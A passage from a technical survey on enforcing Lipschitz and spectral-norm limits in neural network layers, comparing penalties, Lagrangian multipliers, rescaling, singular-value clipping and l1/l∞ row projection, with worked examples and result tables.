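In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) reimplemented Parseval training with β = 0.01 and applied the update to whole matrices. This lowers a singular value of 1.1 by about 0.0023 per step, a much stronger pull. Their 18-layer residual networks were again slightly more accurate on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images than ordinary ones. Parseval training combined with the paper's own regularizer did best under random noise and adversarial attacks. When the researchers switched off 40% of the neurons at random, however, the Parseval networks did worse than ordinary ones. They tested robustness only with noise, attacks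 and simulated hardware faults, so the paper doesn't provide a certificate either.

### What a measured deviation from orthogonality implies

Luo and colleagues write that minimizing ‖WᵀW − I‖_F ensures a spectral norm of at most 1, and conclude that the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The same passage appears in Luo's doctoral thesis, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025), which contains the review. The statement is correct only if ‖WᵀW − I‖_F reaches exactly zero, which training with a penalty doesn't guarantee.

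A small deviation does give a bound, just not a bound of 1. The matrix WᵀW − I is symmetric and has eigenvalues σᵢ² − 1, so its spectral norm is the largest of the numbers |σᵢ² − 1|. If this norm is at most δ, then no σᵢ² exceeds 1 + δ, and

‖W‖₂ ≤ √(1 + δ)

A layer with δ = 0.02 has a spectral norm of at most 1.00995, so the product of the norms of fifty such layers is at most about 1.64.

The value used for δ must be an upper bound, which rules out power iteration. The Frobenius norm of the deviation is a valid upper bound but can be loose. If W has 1,000 columns and all its singular values are 1.01, the Frobenius norm of the deviation is 0.64 and the resulting bound is 1.28. This is far tighter than the Frobenius norm of W, which is about 32. Gram iteration on W would give a bound close to 1.01.

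If W has more columns than rows, some eigenvalues of WᵀW are zero, so δ is at least 1 and the bound can't fall below √2. Measuring WWᵀ − I instead avoids this.

For convolutions, the deviation must be measured on the layer, not just on its kernel. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet, 2021) stresses that an orthogonal reshaped kernel R does not make the layer orthogonal. For example, multiplying the 3×3 averaging filter by 3 makes all nine weights 1/3. Its R is then a single row with Euclidean norm 1, so the deviation is zero, but the layer has norm 3.

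Cisse and colleagues allow for this by dividing the layer's output by a constant. They derive the constant for one-dimensional inputs, where it is √k for a filter of width k. For k×k image filters, the safe constant is k, because ‖W‖₂ ≤ k‖R‖₂. Lassance and colleagues give √(2k + 1), where k is the kernel size. This is about 2.65 for the 3×3 filters in their network, and dividing by it would still leave the filter above with norm 1.13, even though its kernel is orthogonal.

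Achour and colleagues, building on earlier work by Wang and colleagues, study a penalty called L_orth that measures how far the layer itself is from orthogonal. It convolves the layer's filters with one another, which gives the filters of the combined operation WWᵀ, and sums the squared differences between these and the filters of the identity. If the layer has more output dimensions than input dimensions, the definition subtracts a constant so that an orthogonal layer still scores zero. With circular padding, L_orth is zero exactly when the layer is orthogonal, and computing it takes the same work for any image size.

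Training never brings the penalty L_orth to exactly zero. Achour and colleagues proved that when L_orth is tiny, such as 10⁻⁹, the layer is close to orthogonal and remains so as the image grows.

For stride 1, a simple explicit bound follows from the inequality ‖W‖₂ ≤ k‖R‖₂. The error WWᵀ − I is itself a convolution, with filters of width 2k − 1 whose squared weights sum to L_orth. Applying the inequality to this error convolution gives δ ≤ (2k − 1)√L_orth, and so

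‖W‖₂ ≤ √(1 + (2k − 1)√L_orth)

With 3×3 filters, the layer's norm is at most 1.025 when L_orth is 0.0001, and at most 1.22 when L_orth is 0.01. This bound is the same for every image size, so it also covers zero padding, where the norm never exceeds the norm with circular padding on a somewhat larger image.

In experiments on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, Achour and colleagues found that the coefficient on L_orth controlled a trade-off between accuracy and orthogonality. A user who needs a particular norm therefore has to search for the coefficient that produces it.

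### When no fixed coefficient works

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is often the wrong tool for a requirement that a model must meet. Their criticism concerns penalties that add a fixed multiple of the quantity to be bounded to the loss, such as a penalty on the spectral norm itself.

Searching for the penalty coefficient can take a lot of compute, because each trial is a full training run. In one experiment, a network had to use at most half of its weights, and a systematic search needed seven runs to get within one percentage point of that level.

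The search can also fail because no suitable coefficient exists. Ramirez and colleagues give an example with one variable x between 0 and π/2. The loss is cos x and the requirement is sin x ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1. Since cos x falls as x grows, the best choice is the largest permitted x, arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this x is about 0.524 and the loss is about 0.866.

A fixed penalty replaces this problem with minimizing cos x + c sin x, where c is the penalty coefficient. This function is concave over the whole range, so its minimum is always at an endpoint, and no coefficient gives x = 0.524. The function equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is less than 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and violates the requirement. If c is greater than 1, the minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0, well within the requirement, but the loss is at its highest. If c is 1, the two endpoints tie.

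If the loss and the limited quantity are both convex, some coefficient does recover the constrained solution. An operator norm is a convex function of the weights, but the training loss of a deep network generally isn't. A suitable λ may therefore not exist for a network, though the example doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

### Penalties that can reach the target

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations, which depend only on how far a quantity is from satisfying its constraint. One such penalty, the hinge, can reach the target exactly. In the one-weight example with loss (w − 3)²/2, the penalty λ max(0, w − 1) puts the minimum at 3 − λ when λ is below 2, and at exactly 1 when λ is 2 or more. The loss gradient has magnitude 2 at the target, and the hinge's gradient, unlike the orthogonality penalty's, has its full magnitude λ as soon as w exceeds 1. Optimization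 textbooks call such a penalty exact, because a large enough finite coefficient recovers the constrained solution.

The hinge also solves the cosine example. For ε = 0.5, the minimum of cos x + λ max(0, sin x − 0.5) is at x = 0.524 for every λ above about 1.73. Gradient descent can still miss this minimum. With λ = 2, for example, a run that starts beyond x = 1.11 moves to π/2 instead.

Squaring the hinge makes the penalty smooth, but the minimum no longer meets the bound exactly. With the penalty (λ/2) max(0, w − 1)², the one-weight example has its minimum at 1 + 2/(1 + λ), which is above 1 for every λ. The exemption covers the orthogonality penalty, which is a squared penalty on violations of WᵀW = I, but this penalty also misses its target because its gradient goes to zero as the weights approach it. Classical methods address this by raising the coefficient in stages.

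A practical drawback of the hinge is that its gradient jumps at the target. With λ = 10 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight just above 1 drops by about 0.08 in one step, and a weight just below 1 rises by about 0.02. The weight keeps oscillating between roughly 0.92 and 1.02, and training may end at any point in the cycle. Lowering the learning rate toward the end of training narrows this range, and placing the hinge slightly below the real limit leaves room for the remaining oscillation.

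Another way to reach the target is to let the coefficient adjust itself during training. In this Lagrangian method, each layer has its own coefficient λ, called a multiplier, which starts at zero. The weights take gradient steps on the loss plus λ(‖W‖ − c), while the multiplier follows the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η_d(‖W‖ − c))

with its own step size η_d. The multiplier rises as long as the norm is too large and falls when the norm is below the target. In the one-weight example it settles at 2, exactly the strength needed to hold w at 1. Each layer finds its own value, so the method avoids the problem of one λ for layers that need different ones.

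Ramirez and colleagues compared fixed penalty coefficients with multipliers updated during training, on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed coefficients and used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the fixed coefficients came within a percentage point of 70%, and the nearest gave 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a coefficient that works. With multipliers, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%, and each run took about 5% longer to train.

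On the cosine example, the simple rule fails, and x either oscillates or gets stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier by making it respond to changes in the violation as well as to its size. The amount of damping is another setting to tune, but with enough of it, x converged to the correct value at every ε they tested.

Learned multipliers don't guarantee that the limit is met either. In the classification task, 5 of the 15 successful runs ended between 69.93% and 69.99%, short of the required 70%. Such a small shortfall may be acceptable for a class probability, but a certificate calculated with c = 1 is invalid if a layer's norm is 1.001 and nothing else in the calculation makes up for it.

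Two of the objections that Ramirez and colleagues discuss apply unusually weakly to layer norms. One is that a requirement met on the training data may fail on new data, but a layer's norm depends only on its weights. The other is that small batches of data give noisy estimates of the violation, but computing a norm needs no data. Ramirez and colleagues also advise enforcing a requirement directly, for example by projection, when the permitted set has a structure that means this takes little computation. They consider penalties suitable for preferences, which would include keeping norms moderate to improve accuracy on new data.

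### A hinge-type penalty on ResNet18

Delattre and colleagues tested how closely such a penalty can control a real network. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with a target norm of 1 for every convolutional layer. Their penalty was 0.1 times the layer's estimated norm whenever the estimate exceeded 1, and zero otherwise, which has the same gradient as a hinge with λ = 0.1. They repeated the training with different norm estimators, then measured the trained layers' norms with the exact method for circular padding.

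With Gram iteration, all the layer norms in the histogram are at the target. The learning rate fell toward zero over the run, which probably helped, since smaller steps reduce the oscillation around the hinge. Weight decay, tuned to bring the norms as close to 1 as possible, controlled them only roughly. With the estimator of Singla and Feizi, the norms scattered around 1 and the largest was 1.1. If twenty layers all had that norm, the product of their norms would be 6.7.

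Delattre and colleagues attribute the scatter to the looseness of that bound. But an estimate that is too high turns the penalty on too early and should leave norms below the target. The norm of 1.1 more likely arose because the estimator ran only ten rounds of power iteration. With so few rounds, the estimate can be below 1 for a layer whose norm is above 1, which switches the penalty off.

The choice of estimator also affected accuracy and training time:

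| Estimator used in the penalty | Test accuracy (%) | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.32 ± 0.12 | 11.4 |
| Weight decay only | 93.30 ± 0.19 | 11.4 |
| Power iteration on the full layer | 93.27 ± 0.13 | 95.0 |
| Singla and Feizi | 93.29 ± 0.15 | 38.4 |
| Fast closed-form bound | 90.66 ± 0.26 | 37.4 |
| Gram iteration | 93.48 ± 0.08 | 31.9 |
| Exact singular values | not completed | 6,750 |

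The closed-form bound overestimates the norms, so penalizing it pushed some layers well below the target, and accuracy fell by almost three percentage points. The other penalties caused essentially no loss of accuracy. Gram iteration gave slightly higher accuracy than training without a penalty, but it nearly tripled the training time.

The penalty slowed training much less on larger images. On ImageNet, at 256×256 pixels, an epoch took 782 seconds with the Gram penalty and 746 without it. Accuracy was 70.77% with the penalty and 69.76% with weight decay alone. Training an existing network for ten more epochs with the penalty gave 70.50%, so it doesn't have to be retrained from scratch.

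## Rescaling or projecting after each step in the l2 norm

With a penalty, a layer's final norm depends on the balance between the gradients of the loss and the penalty. Correcting the weights after every optimizer step sets the norm directly, as accurately as the norm is measured.

### The algorithm

Gouk and colleagues leave ordinary training as it is and add a correction at the end of each step:

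1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of training data.
2. Let the optimizer update all the weights as usual.
3. Measure the operator norm ‖W‖ of each updated layer.
4. Replace each W with W / max(1, ‖W‖/c).

If a layer's norm is 0.8 and the target c is 1, the divisor is 1 and nothing changes. If the norm is 2, all the layer's weights are halved and its biases stay the same. For a plain chain of n layers whose activations have Lipschitz constant 1, the product bound is then at most cⁿ.

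The method has no penalty coefficient to tune, and step 2 works with any optimizer. Gouk and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum in some experiments and AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimizer, in others.

### Rescaling against clipping

Step 4 rescales the whole matrix. Singular value clipping lowers only the singular values above c and keeps the singular vectors. Gouk and colleagues describe rescaling as moving W to the closest allowed matrix, measured by the operator norm of the difference. This is true, but clipping moves W the same distance.

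To see this, let σ₁ be the norm of W, with σ₁ > c, and let X be any matrix of norm at most c. By the triangle inequality,

‖W − X‖₂ ≥ ‖W‖₂ − ‖X‖₂ ≥ σ₁ − c

Rescaling changes W by (1 − c/σ₁)W, which has spectral norm σ₁ − c. Clipping reduces each singular value σᵢ above c by σᵢ − c, so its change to W also has spectral norm σ₁ − c. Both methods therefore make the smallest change in that norm that brings the norm of W down to c.

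In the Frobenius norm, clipping alone gives the nearest matrix. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* quotes this result from earlier work, and the proof is short. Write W = UΣVᵀ and Y = UᵀXV. Multiplying by orthogonal matrices changes neither norm, so Y has spectral norm at most c, and none of its entries can exceed c. Then

‖W − X‖_F² = ‖Σ − Y‖_F² ≥ Σᵢ (σᵢ − yᵢᵢ)² ≥ the sum of (σᵢ − c)² over all σᵢ > c

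Equality requires Y to be diagonal with entries min(σᵢ, c), which is clipping.

For the matrix diag(2, 1.5, 0.5) with c = 1, four possible corrections give:

| Correction | New singular values | Spectral norm | Frobenius distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | 1, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Clipping | 1, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Orthonormalization | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| Top singular value only | 1, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 |

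The last correction moves the weights least because it doesn't finish the job.

The difference between rescaling and clipping grows over many steps. Suppose each optimizer step raises the largest singular value from 1 to 1.01 and doesn't change another that starts at 0.5. Rescaling divides both by 1.01 after each step, so the smaller one falls to 0.18 after 100 steps, while clipping leaves it at 0.5. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, argue that rescaling can hurt training because the corrected layer may behave very differently from the one the optimizer produced.

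*Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) reports that clipping did better than rescaling in almost all tests on VGG-19, an image network without residual connections. But clipping used exact singular values, while rescaling estimated the largest one with a single round of power iteration, so the difference in results may be due to the correction method, the accuracy of the measurement, or both.

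Rescaling has practical advantages over clipping. It needs only one number per layer, an estimate of the layer's norm, and if that estimate is an upper bound, the rescaled layer is certain to meet the limit. Clipping needs the singular vectors for every singular value above c, or an approximation that avoids computing them.

### Correcting only the largest singular value

Power iteration yields the top singular value σ₁ and its vectors u and v cheaply, which suggests a shortcut:

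W ← W + (c − σ₁)uvᵀ

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) call this the spectral hammer in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. It sets the largest singular value to c and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, it leaves 1.5 in place, and in general a single optimizer step can push several singular values over the limit.

How often that happens depends on the optimizer. Adam's updates tend to have only a few large singular values, so correcting one per step may be nearly enough. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all the singular values of its update about the same size. Newhouse and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with Muon and plotted the hidden layer's norm under six methods. The norm exceeded the target only with the hammer, and it began to approach the target near the end of the 50 epochs, as the learning rate fell to zero.

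Repeating the hammer until no singular value exceeds c gives exact clipping. For diag(2, 1.5, 0.5), two applications are enough. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' FastClip works this way, but to save time it corrects only one singular value per layer every 100 training steps. A layer with ten values above the limit would need about 1,000 steps, even if the optimizer pushed no others over it in the meantime. Their trained networks had layer norms very close to the target of 1, so this pace can be enough in practice, though it doesn't guarantee that the norms are within the limit at any particular step.

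A method that corrects one singular value at a time also has to restart power iteration from a new vector. To save work, implementations usually start each power iteration from the vector found at the previous step. After the first correction in the example, that vector is still a singular vector, but its singular value is now 1. Power iteration started there keeps returning 1, while the true norm is 1.5. FastClip avoids this by drawing a new random vector after each correction. Rescaling doesn't have this problem because it keeps the singular values in the same order.

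### Clipping with matrix products

A full singular value decomposition at every step is slow on graphics processors. Newhouse and colleagues describe a substitute called spectral hard cap, based on work by Cesista, one of the paper's authors. It starts from an identity for ordinary numbers:

min(σ, c) = ½(c + σ − |c − σ|)

The absolute value |x| equals x times its sign, so the only difficult operation is taking a sign. For a matrix W = UΣVᵀ, the counterpart is msign(W) = UVᵀ, which replaces every nonzero singular value with 1. With M = msign(W) and N = msign(cM − W), the clipped matrix is

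½[cM + W − (cM − W)NᵀM]

The Newton–Schulz iteration approximates msign using only matrix products. Its simplest version repeats the Parseval update with β = 0.5, which maps each singular value σ to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Over four rounds, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. Very small values take longer to approach 1, because each round multiplies them by only about 1.5.

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds leaves an error that recurs at every training step. Suppose c = 1 and the approximation returns 0.99 wherever the exact answer is 1. One application of the hard cap then raises a singular value of 0.5, which should not change, to 0.505, and 100 applications raise it to 0.81. If the approximation returns 1.01 instead, the cap rises to 1.01, and 50 applications reduce a singular value of 0.5 to 0.17.

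Early in training, the optimizer's steps are large enough to counteract such drift. As the learning rate falls to zero, the steps become too small to do this, but the error per application stays the same, so Newhouse and colleagues warn that errors can compound late in training. Their alternative, spectral soft cap, adjusts its strength to the learning rate. They used both caps only with Muon, whose updates have a known maximum size, and did not try them with Adam.

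Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, uses a different expression that needs two approximate signs. Write s(W) = c·msign(W) for the matrix with every singular value set to c. The clipped matrix is

W − (W − s(W))P

where P is 1 in each singular direction whose value exceeds c and 0 in the others. An error in P has little effect near the threshold. If σ is 1.01 and P comes out as 0.5 instead of 1, the result is 1.005. Far from the threshold P has to be more accurate, since σ = 2 and P = 0.99 give 1.01. Pethick suggests removing any remaining excess by rescaling with a certified upper bound on the norm. This combination preserves most of the smaller singular values and still ends with a guarantee.

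Projected Scion, from *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026), clips singular values into an interval after every optimizer step, so it raises small ones as well as lowering large ones. Newhouse and colleagues also describe a partial correction, which moves W only a fraction κ of the way to its clipped version. If no optimizer step has norm above η, the layer's norm settles at no more than c + η(1 − κ)/κ, where c is the target. With c = 1, κ = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this bound is 1.09. The excess over c disappears only as the learning rate goes to zero.

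### Clipped convolutions outgrow their kernels

Clipping the singular values of a circular convolution gives another circular convolution, because the singular vectors stay the same. But the new filter can be as wide as the image, so *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* sets the weights outside the original k×k window to zero. This is also a Frobenius projection, onto the set of convolutions with k×k filters, and it can raise the norm above c again.

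For example, on a ring of four pixels, the one-dimensional filter (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) multiplies a constant signal by 1.5 and every other frequency by at most 0.5 in size. Clipping to c = 1 therefore lowers only the response to constant signals. It subtracts 0.125 from the weight at each of the four positions, which gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.375) and a new fourth weight of −0.125. Dropping the fourth weight leaves a filter with norm 1.125.

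Clipping and cutting a second time gives 1.031, and a third time gives 1.008. Alternating the two projections indefinitely converges to a filter that meets both conditions, though not necessarily the nearest one. Dykstra's algorithm, which is more complicated, finds the nearest one. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* reports that a single pair of projections often brought the norm close to the target, and leaves the remaining rounds to later training steps. The layer's norm may therefore still be slightly above c when training ends.

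Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude more broadly that convolutions can't have arbitrary singular values and that methods which clip the whole spectrum at once can't be correct. They prove, for example, that a circular layer with one input channel has most of its singular values in equal pairs. But the clipped layer doesn't fit its kernel because the filter width is limited, not because of the pairing, which clipping preserves.

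FastClip takes gradient steps on the kernel itself to shrink the layer's response to its top singular vector. The layer therefore remains a convolution with the same kernel size, and the method works with any padding and stride. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tried four combinations of filter size, padding and stride in a small network with one convolutional layer and a target norm of 1. FastClip was the only method they tested that reached the target in all four.

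They recommend a step size slightly below 1 for convolutions, but some filters need a much smaller one. For a 3×3 averaging filter with circular padding, a step of size s lowers each of the nine weights by s(σ₁ − c), so the norm falls by nine times that amount. A step of size 1/9 reaches the target c exactly, and repeated steps larger than 2/9 diverge.

Rescaling avoids all of this, because dividing a kernel by a number doesn't change its size.

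### How often to correct

Gouk and colleagues correct after every step. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* clips every 100 steps, and finds that clipping at every step gave, at best, slightly worse accuracy. Clipping at every step was also slow, taking 11,004 seconds for 10,000 batches of CIFAR-10. Jia (2016), in *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding*, usually corrects once per pass through the training data (every 391 steps on CIFAR-10) and reports that the added time is negligible.

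The norm can grow between corrections. If no optimizer step changes a layer by more than 0.001 in spectral norm, a layer that starts at norm 1 can reach 1.1 after 100 steps without correction. A certificate still holds as long as the last operation on the weights is a correction. Saved checkpoints also need a final correction, and reported accuracy should come from the corrected weights, because the correction changes the network's outputs.

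Averaging weights over several training steps is a common way to smooth out noise. If every matrix in the average meets the norm limit, then by the triangle inequality the average does too, but an average of uncorrected matrices may exceed the limit.

Jia's method also allows some slack by design, because it clips singular values to the range from 1/(1 + ε) to 1 + ε for a small constant ε.

### Momentum and Adam

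With momentum, the optimizer updates the weights using a decaying sum of past gradients. The correction in step 4 changes the weights but not this sum, so later updates keep pushing the weights against the limit.

Momentum can carry a weight much further past the limit before each projection. For the one-weight loss (w − 3)²/2 from the discussion of penalties, with a limit of 1, the gradient at the limit is −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent moves the weight from 1 to 1.2, and projection returns it to 1. With a momentum coefficient of 0.9, the weighted sum of past gradients builds up to −20, so each step moves the weight from 1 to 3 before projection returns it to 1.

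The final weight is correct either way. In a matrix, however, rescaling after a push like this on the top singular value also shrinks the other singular values. If the top value jumps from 1 to 3 at every step, clipping leaves another singular value of 0.5 unchanged, but rescaling divides it by 3 each time, so it falls to 0.006 in four steps unless the loss pushes it back up.

Momentum also keeps the weight at the limit for longer after the gradient reverses. If the gradient in the example flips from −2 to 2, the accumulated sum keeps pointing outward for six more steps. One can fix this by subtracting from the sum the part of the movement that the correction cancelled. Pethick instead normalizes the update after applying momentum, so that no step has a norm above ηc. With η = 0.03 and c = 1, a layer's norm can reach at most 1.03 before clipping, however long the gradient has pointed the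 same way.

Adam causes a different problem, because it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Consider a layer with one output and two weights, a norm limit of 1, and the loss −2w₁ − w₂. The layer's norm is √(w₁² + w₂²), so the best allowed weights are (0.894, 0.447), which point directly opposite the gradient and give a loss of −2.24. Once Adam's running estimates settle, dividing by them removes the difference between the two gradients, so both weights move by the same amount. With rescaling after each step, the weights converge to (0.707, 0.707), where the loss is −2.12.

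The limit holds exactly, but training has converged to the wrong point. Adam's step in effect uses a distance that weights each matrix entry differently, while the correction uses ordinary Euclidean distance. Projecting with Adam's distance would fix the mismatch, but that projection has no simple formula for the spectral norm.

In experiments on certified robustness, Pethick avoids the conflict by giving each optimizer a constraint that suits it, limiting the spectral norm for Muon and the size of each entry for Adam. An entry limit of c/√(dm) keeps the spectral norm of a d×m matrix at or below c, because the Frobenius norm is then at most c. This limit is strict. For a 64×256 matrix and c = 1, no entry may exceed 1/128 in size.

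### Batch normalization can undo the correction

Batch normalization divides each channel i of a layer's output by its standard deviation √Varᵢ, then multiplies it by a learned scale γᵢ. The norm of this operation is the largest |γᵢ|/√Varᵢ over the channels. Implementations add a small constant to the variance Varᵢ.

Suppose a convolution has norm 2, its outputs have standard deviation 1, and every γ is 1. The convolution and batch normalization together then have norm 2. Rescaling the convolution to norm 1 halves the standard deviation of its outputs, so batch normalization now multiplies them by 2. The pair still computes the same function, with norm 2, so limiting the norm of the convolution alone has no effect on the pair.

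Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues observed this compensation with clipping, although clipping cancels less exactly than rescaling. In a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, lowering the limit on the convolution's norm raised the norm of the batch normalization layer, so the norm of the two layers combined fell only slightly. In a ResNet-18 whose convolutions they had clipped to 1, some pairs of convolution and batch normalization layers still had combined norms far above 1.

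Gouk and colleagues apply step 4 to batch normalization too, by dividing γ whenever the layer's norm exceeds c. They use a moving average of the variance because estimates from single batches are noisy. The limit therefore applies to the final network, whose statistics are fixed. If the average variance falls from 0.25 to 0.20 after the last correction, the norm rises by 12% even though γ hasn't changed, so γ needs one more correction once the statistics are final. Jia also limits the batch normalization parameters during training to stop them from distorting a layer whose singular values are all near 1.

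Limiting the convolution and batch normalization separately can be much stricter than necessary. If a convolution multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalization multiplies them by 1 and 10, the pair has norm 1 but the product of the norms is 10. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that separate limits hindered training. They instead clip the convolution to 1 and also apply FastClip to the pair, without limiting batch normalization on its own. In three layers that they plotted, the norm of batch normalization rose to as much as ten times the target, while the norm of the pair moved toward 1. It moved slowly because stability required small correction steps.

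### A hard limit with a soft measurement

Rescaling a layer by its measured norm gives a norm of c only if the measurement is right. Suppose a layer has norm 2 and power iteration returns 1.9. With c = 1, dividing the weights by 1.9 leaves a norm of 1.053. If 50 layers each have this error, the product of their norms is about 13 instead of 1.

If the estimate stays 5% too low, repeating the correction doesn't help. The corrected layer's norm is measured as 1.0, so the next correction divides by 1 and the excess remains. The method then constrains the norm only softly, as a penalty does, and the layer's final norm depends on the estimator's error.

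Newhouse and colleagues used two rounds of power iteration per correction in their largest language models, and the weights' norms exceeded the chosen maximum by around 10%. Gouk and colleagues fitted networks to a curve with one input and one output. The l1, l2 and l∞ norms are identical for single numbers, yet networks limited in different norms fitted the curve differently under the same limit. They suspected that the l2 result had a similar cause, with power iteration underestimating the norms.

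Starting power iteration from the previous step's vector reduces the error with little extra computation. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that, after ten initial rounds, one round per training step was enough to track the top singular value. The estimate is still not an upper bound. Dividing the weights by an upper bound, such as the result of Gram iteration, guarantees a norm of at most 1. If the bound is 1% too high, a layer of norm 2 ends at 0.990.

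### What to look for in a log of norms

The error in the norm estimate used for each correction can't be detected from the estimate itself, so a useful log includes an independent upper bound on the l2 norm just before and just after the correction. Gram iteration gives such a bound, with enough rounds to make it tight. The log should also include the Frobenius norm, which falls when the smaller singular values shrink.

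| Cause | Pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Underestimated norm | The upper bound after correction stays above c, while the training code's own estimate equals c |
| Only the top singular value corrected | An irregular excess after correction, which shrinks as the learning rate falls |
| Clipped kernel cut back to size | An excess right after correction, but none in layers with 1×1 filters |
| Corrections k steps apart | A sawtooth that starts at c and repeats every k steps |
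| Momentum pushing outward | A norm far above c before every correction and equal to c afterward; with rescaling, the Frobenius norm may also fall |
| Fixed error in the hard cap | Norms that keep drifting when the learning rate is almost zero |
| Batch normalization compensating | A steady norm of c for the convolution and a rising norm for the layer after it |

Several of these causes leave a norm above c right after a correction. Repeating the correction, with no optimizer step in between, helps tell them apart. If the cause is a constant percentage error in the estimate, the second correction changes nothing. If the method corrects only the top singular value, the norm drops to the next-largest value or to c. If the cause is cutting the kernel back to size, the excess shrinks with each repetition.

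The mismatch between Adam and Euclidean projection does not show up in the norms, which stay at c as they should. Detecting it requires comparing the training loss with that of a run that uses plain gradient descent or Muon under the same limit.

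## Projecting in the l1 and l∞ norms, and choosing the norm

For the l2 norm, finding the nearest allowed matrix requires a singular value decomposition or an approximation to one. The l1 and l∞ norms depend only on sums of absolute values, so a short, exact calculation finds the nearest allowed matrix.

### Projecting one row at a time

A layer's l∞ norm is its largest absolute row sum, so W meets the limit c if every row has l1 norm at most c. The squared Frobenius distance between two matrices is also the sum of the squared distances between their rows, so projecting W means projecting each row separately onto the l1 ball, the set of vectors with l1 norm at most c. Limiting the layer's l1 norm instead means projecting each column in the same way.

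A row v with l1 norm at most c stays as it is. Otherwise:

1. Sort the absolute values of its entries in descending order, u₁ ≥ u₂ ≥ …
2. Find the largest k for which (u₁ + … + uₖ − c)/k < uₖ, and call it K.
3. Set the threshold τ = (u₁ + … + u_K − c)/K.
4. Reduce each entry's absolute value by τ, stopping at zero, and keep its sign.

Every nonzero entry shrinks by the same amount because a small reduction in any of them lowers the l1 norm equally, whatever the entry's size. But the squared distance rises faster the more an entry has already shrunk, so spreading the reduction evenly moves the row least.

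For the row (0.9, 0.6, −0.3) and c = 1, the expression in step 2 is −0.1, 0.25 and 0.267 for k = 1, 2 and 3. Each is below the matching entry (0.9, 0.6 and 0.3), so K = 3 and τ = 0.267. The projected row is (0.633, 0.333, −0.033).

Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoided the full sort in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions* (2008) and found the exact projection in expected time proportional to the row's length. Condat's *Fast Projection onto the Simplex and the l1 Ball* (2014) gives a faster exact algorithm, which updates the threshold as soon as it identifies an entry that must be zero. *Parallel Newton methods for the continuous quadratic knapsack problem* (2026) calls Condat's algorithm the most widely used for projecting onto a simplex, the set of nonnegative vectors with a fixed sum. Anil and colleagues chose the sorting version because it is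 simple and suits graphics processors.

Their printed algorithm needs two changes before it can project a row of weights. It projects onto the simplex, so it would turn the example row into (0.65, 0.35, 0), and it would raise the row (0.2, 0.1), which is already within the limit, to (0.55, 0.45). The fix is to skip rows that meet the limit, apply the algorithm to the absolute values of the others, and restore the signs. Most l1-ball algorithms use the ball's symmetry under sign changes in this way, according to *Inexact Primal-Dual Gradient Projection Methods for Nonlinear Optimization on Convex Set* (2019).

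### Rescaling the matrix, rescaling rows, or projecting

Rescaling the weights can also meet the limit. Gouk and colleagues divide the whole matrix by its norm, as they do in l2. Cisse and colleagues suggested rescaling individual rows for robustness in l∞, though they tested only l2 constraints. Anil and colleagues instead project each row after every gradient update.

Suppose a layer has the example row and a second row (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), whose absolute sum is only 0.6:

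| Correction, with c = 1 | First row | Second row | Frobenius distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the matrix | (0.5, 0.333, −0.167) | (0.167, −0.111, 0.056) | 0.526 |
| Rescale the offending row | (0.5, 0.333, −0.167) | unchanged | 0.499 |
| Project the offending row | (0.633, 0.333, −0.033) | unchanged | 0.462 |

All three corrections move the matrix by 0.8, the smallest possible amount in the l∞ operator norm, but they affect the other weights differently. Repeatedly rescaling the whole matrix also shrinks the parts that were never over the limit, as it does in l2. Rescaling only the row that exceeds the limit avoids this and takes almost no extra work.

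Rescaling a row has a problem of its own, because it can settle on the wrong weights even with plain gradient descent. Take the loss −2w₁ − w₂ from the discussion of Adam, now with the limit |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1. The best allowed weights are (1, 0), with a loss of −2. Starting from zero, the different combinations settle here:

| Optimizer | Correction | Weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Rescaling | (0.667, 0.333) | −1.67 |
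| Gradient descent | Projection | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Adam | Rescaling | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Adam | Projection | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Adam | Projection in Adam's distance | (1, 0) | −2 |

Gradient descent raises w₁ twice as fast as w₂. Projection then subtracts the same amount from both, so w₁ grows and w₂ shrinks. Rescaling subtracts more from the larger weight, and it cancels the gradient step when w₁ is twice w₂. Adam raises both weights by the same amount and ordinary projection subtracts that amount, so the weights stop changing.

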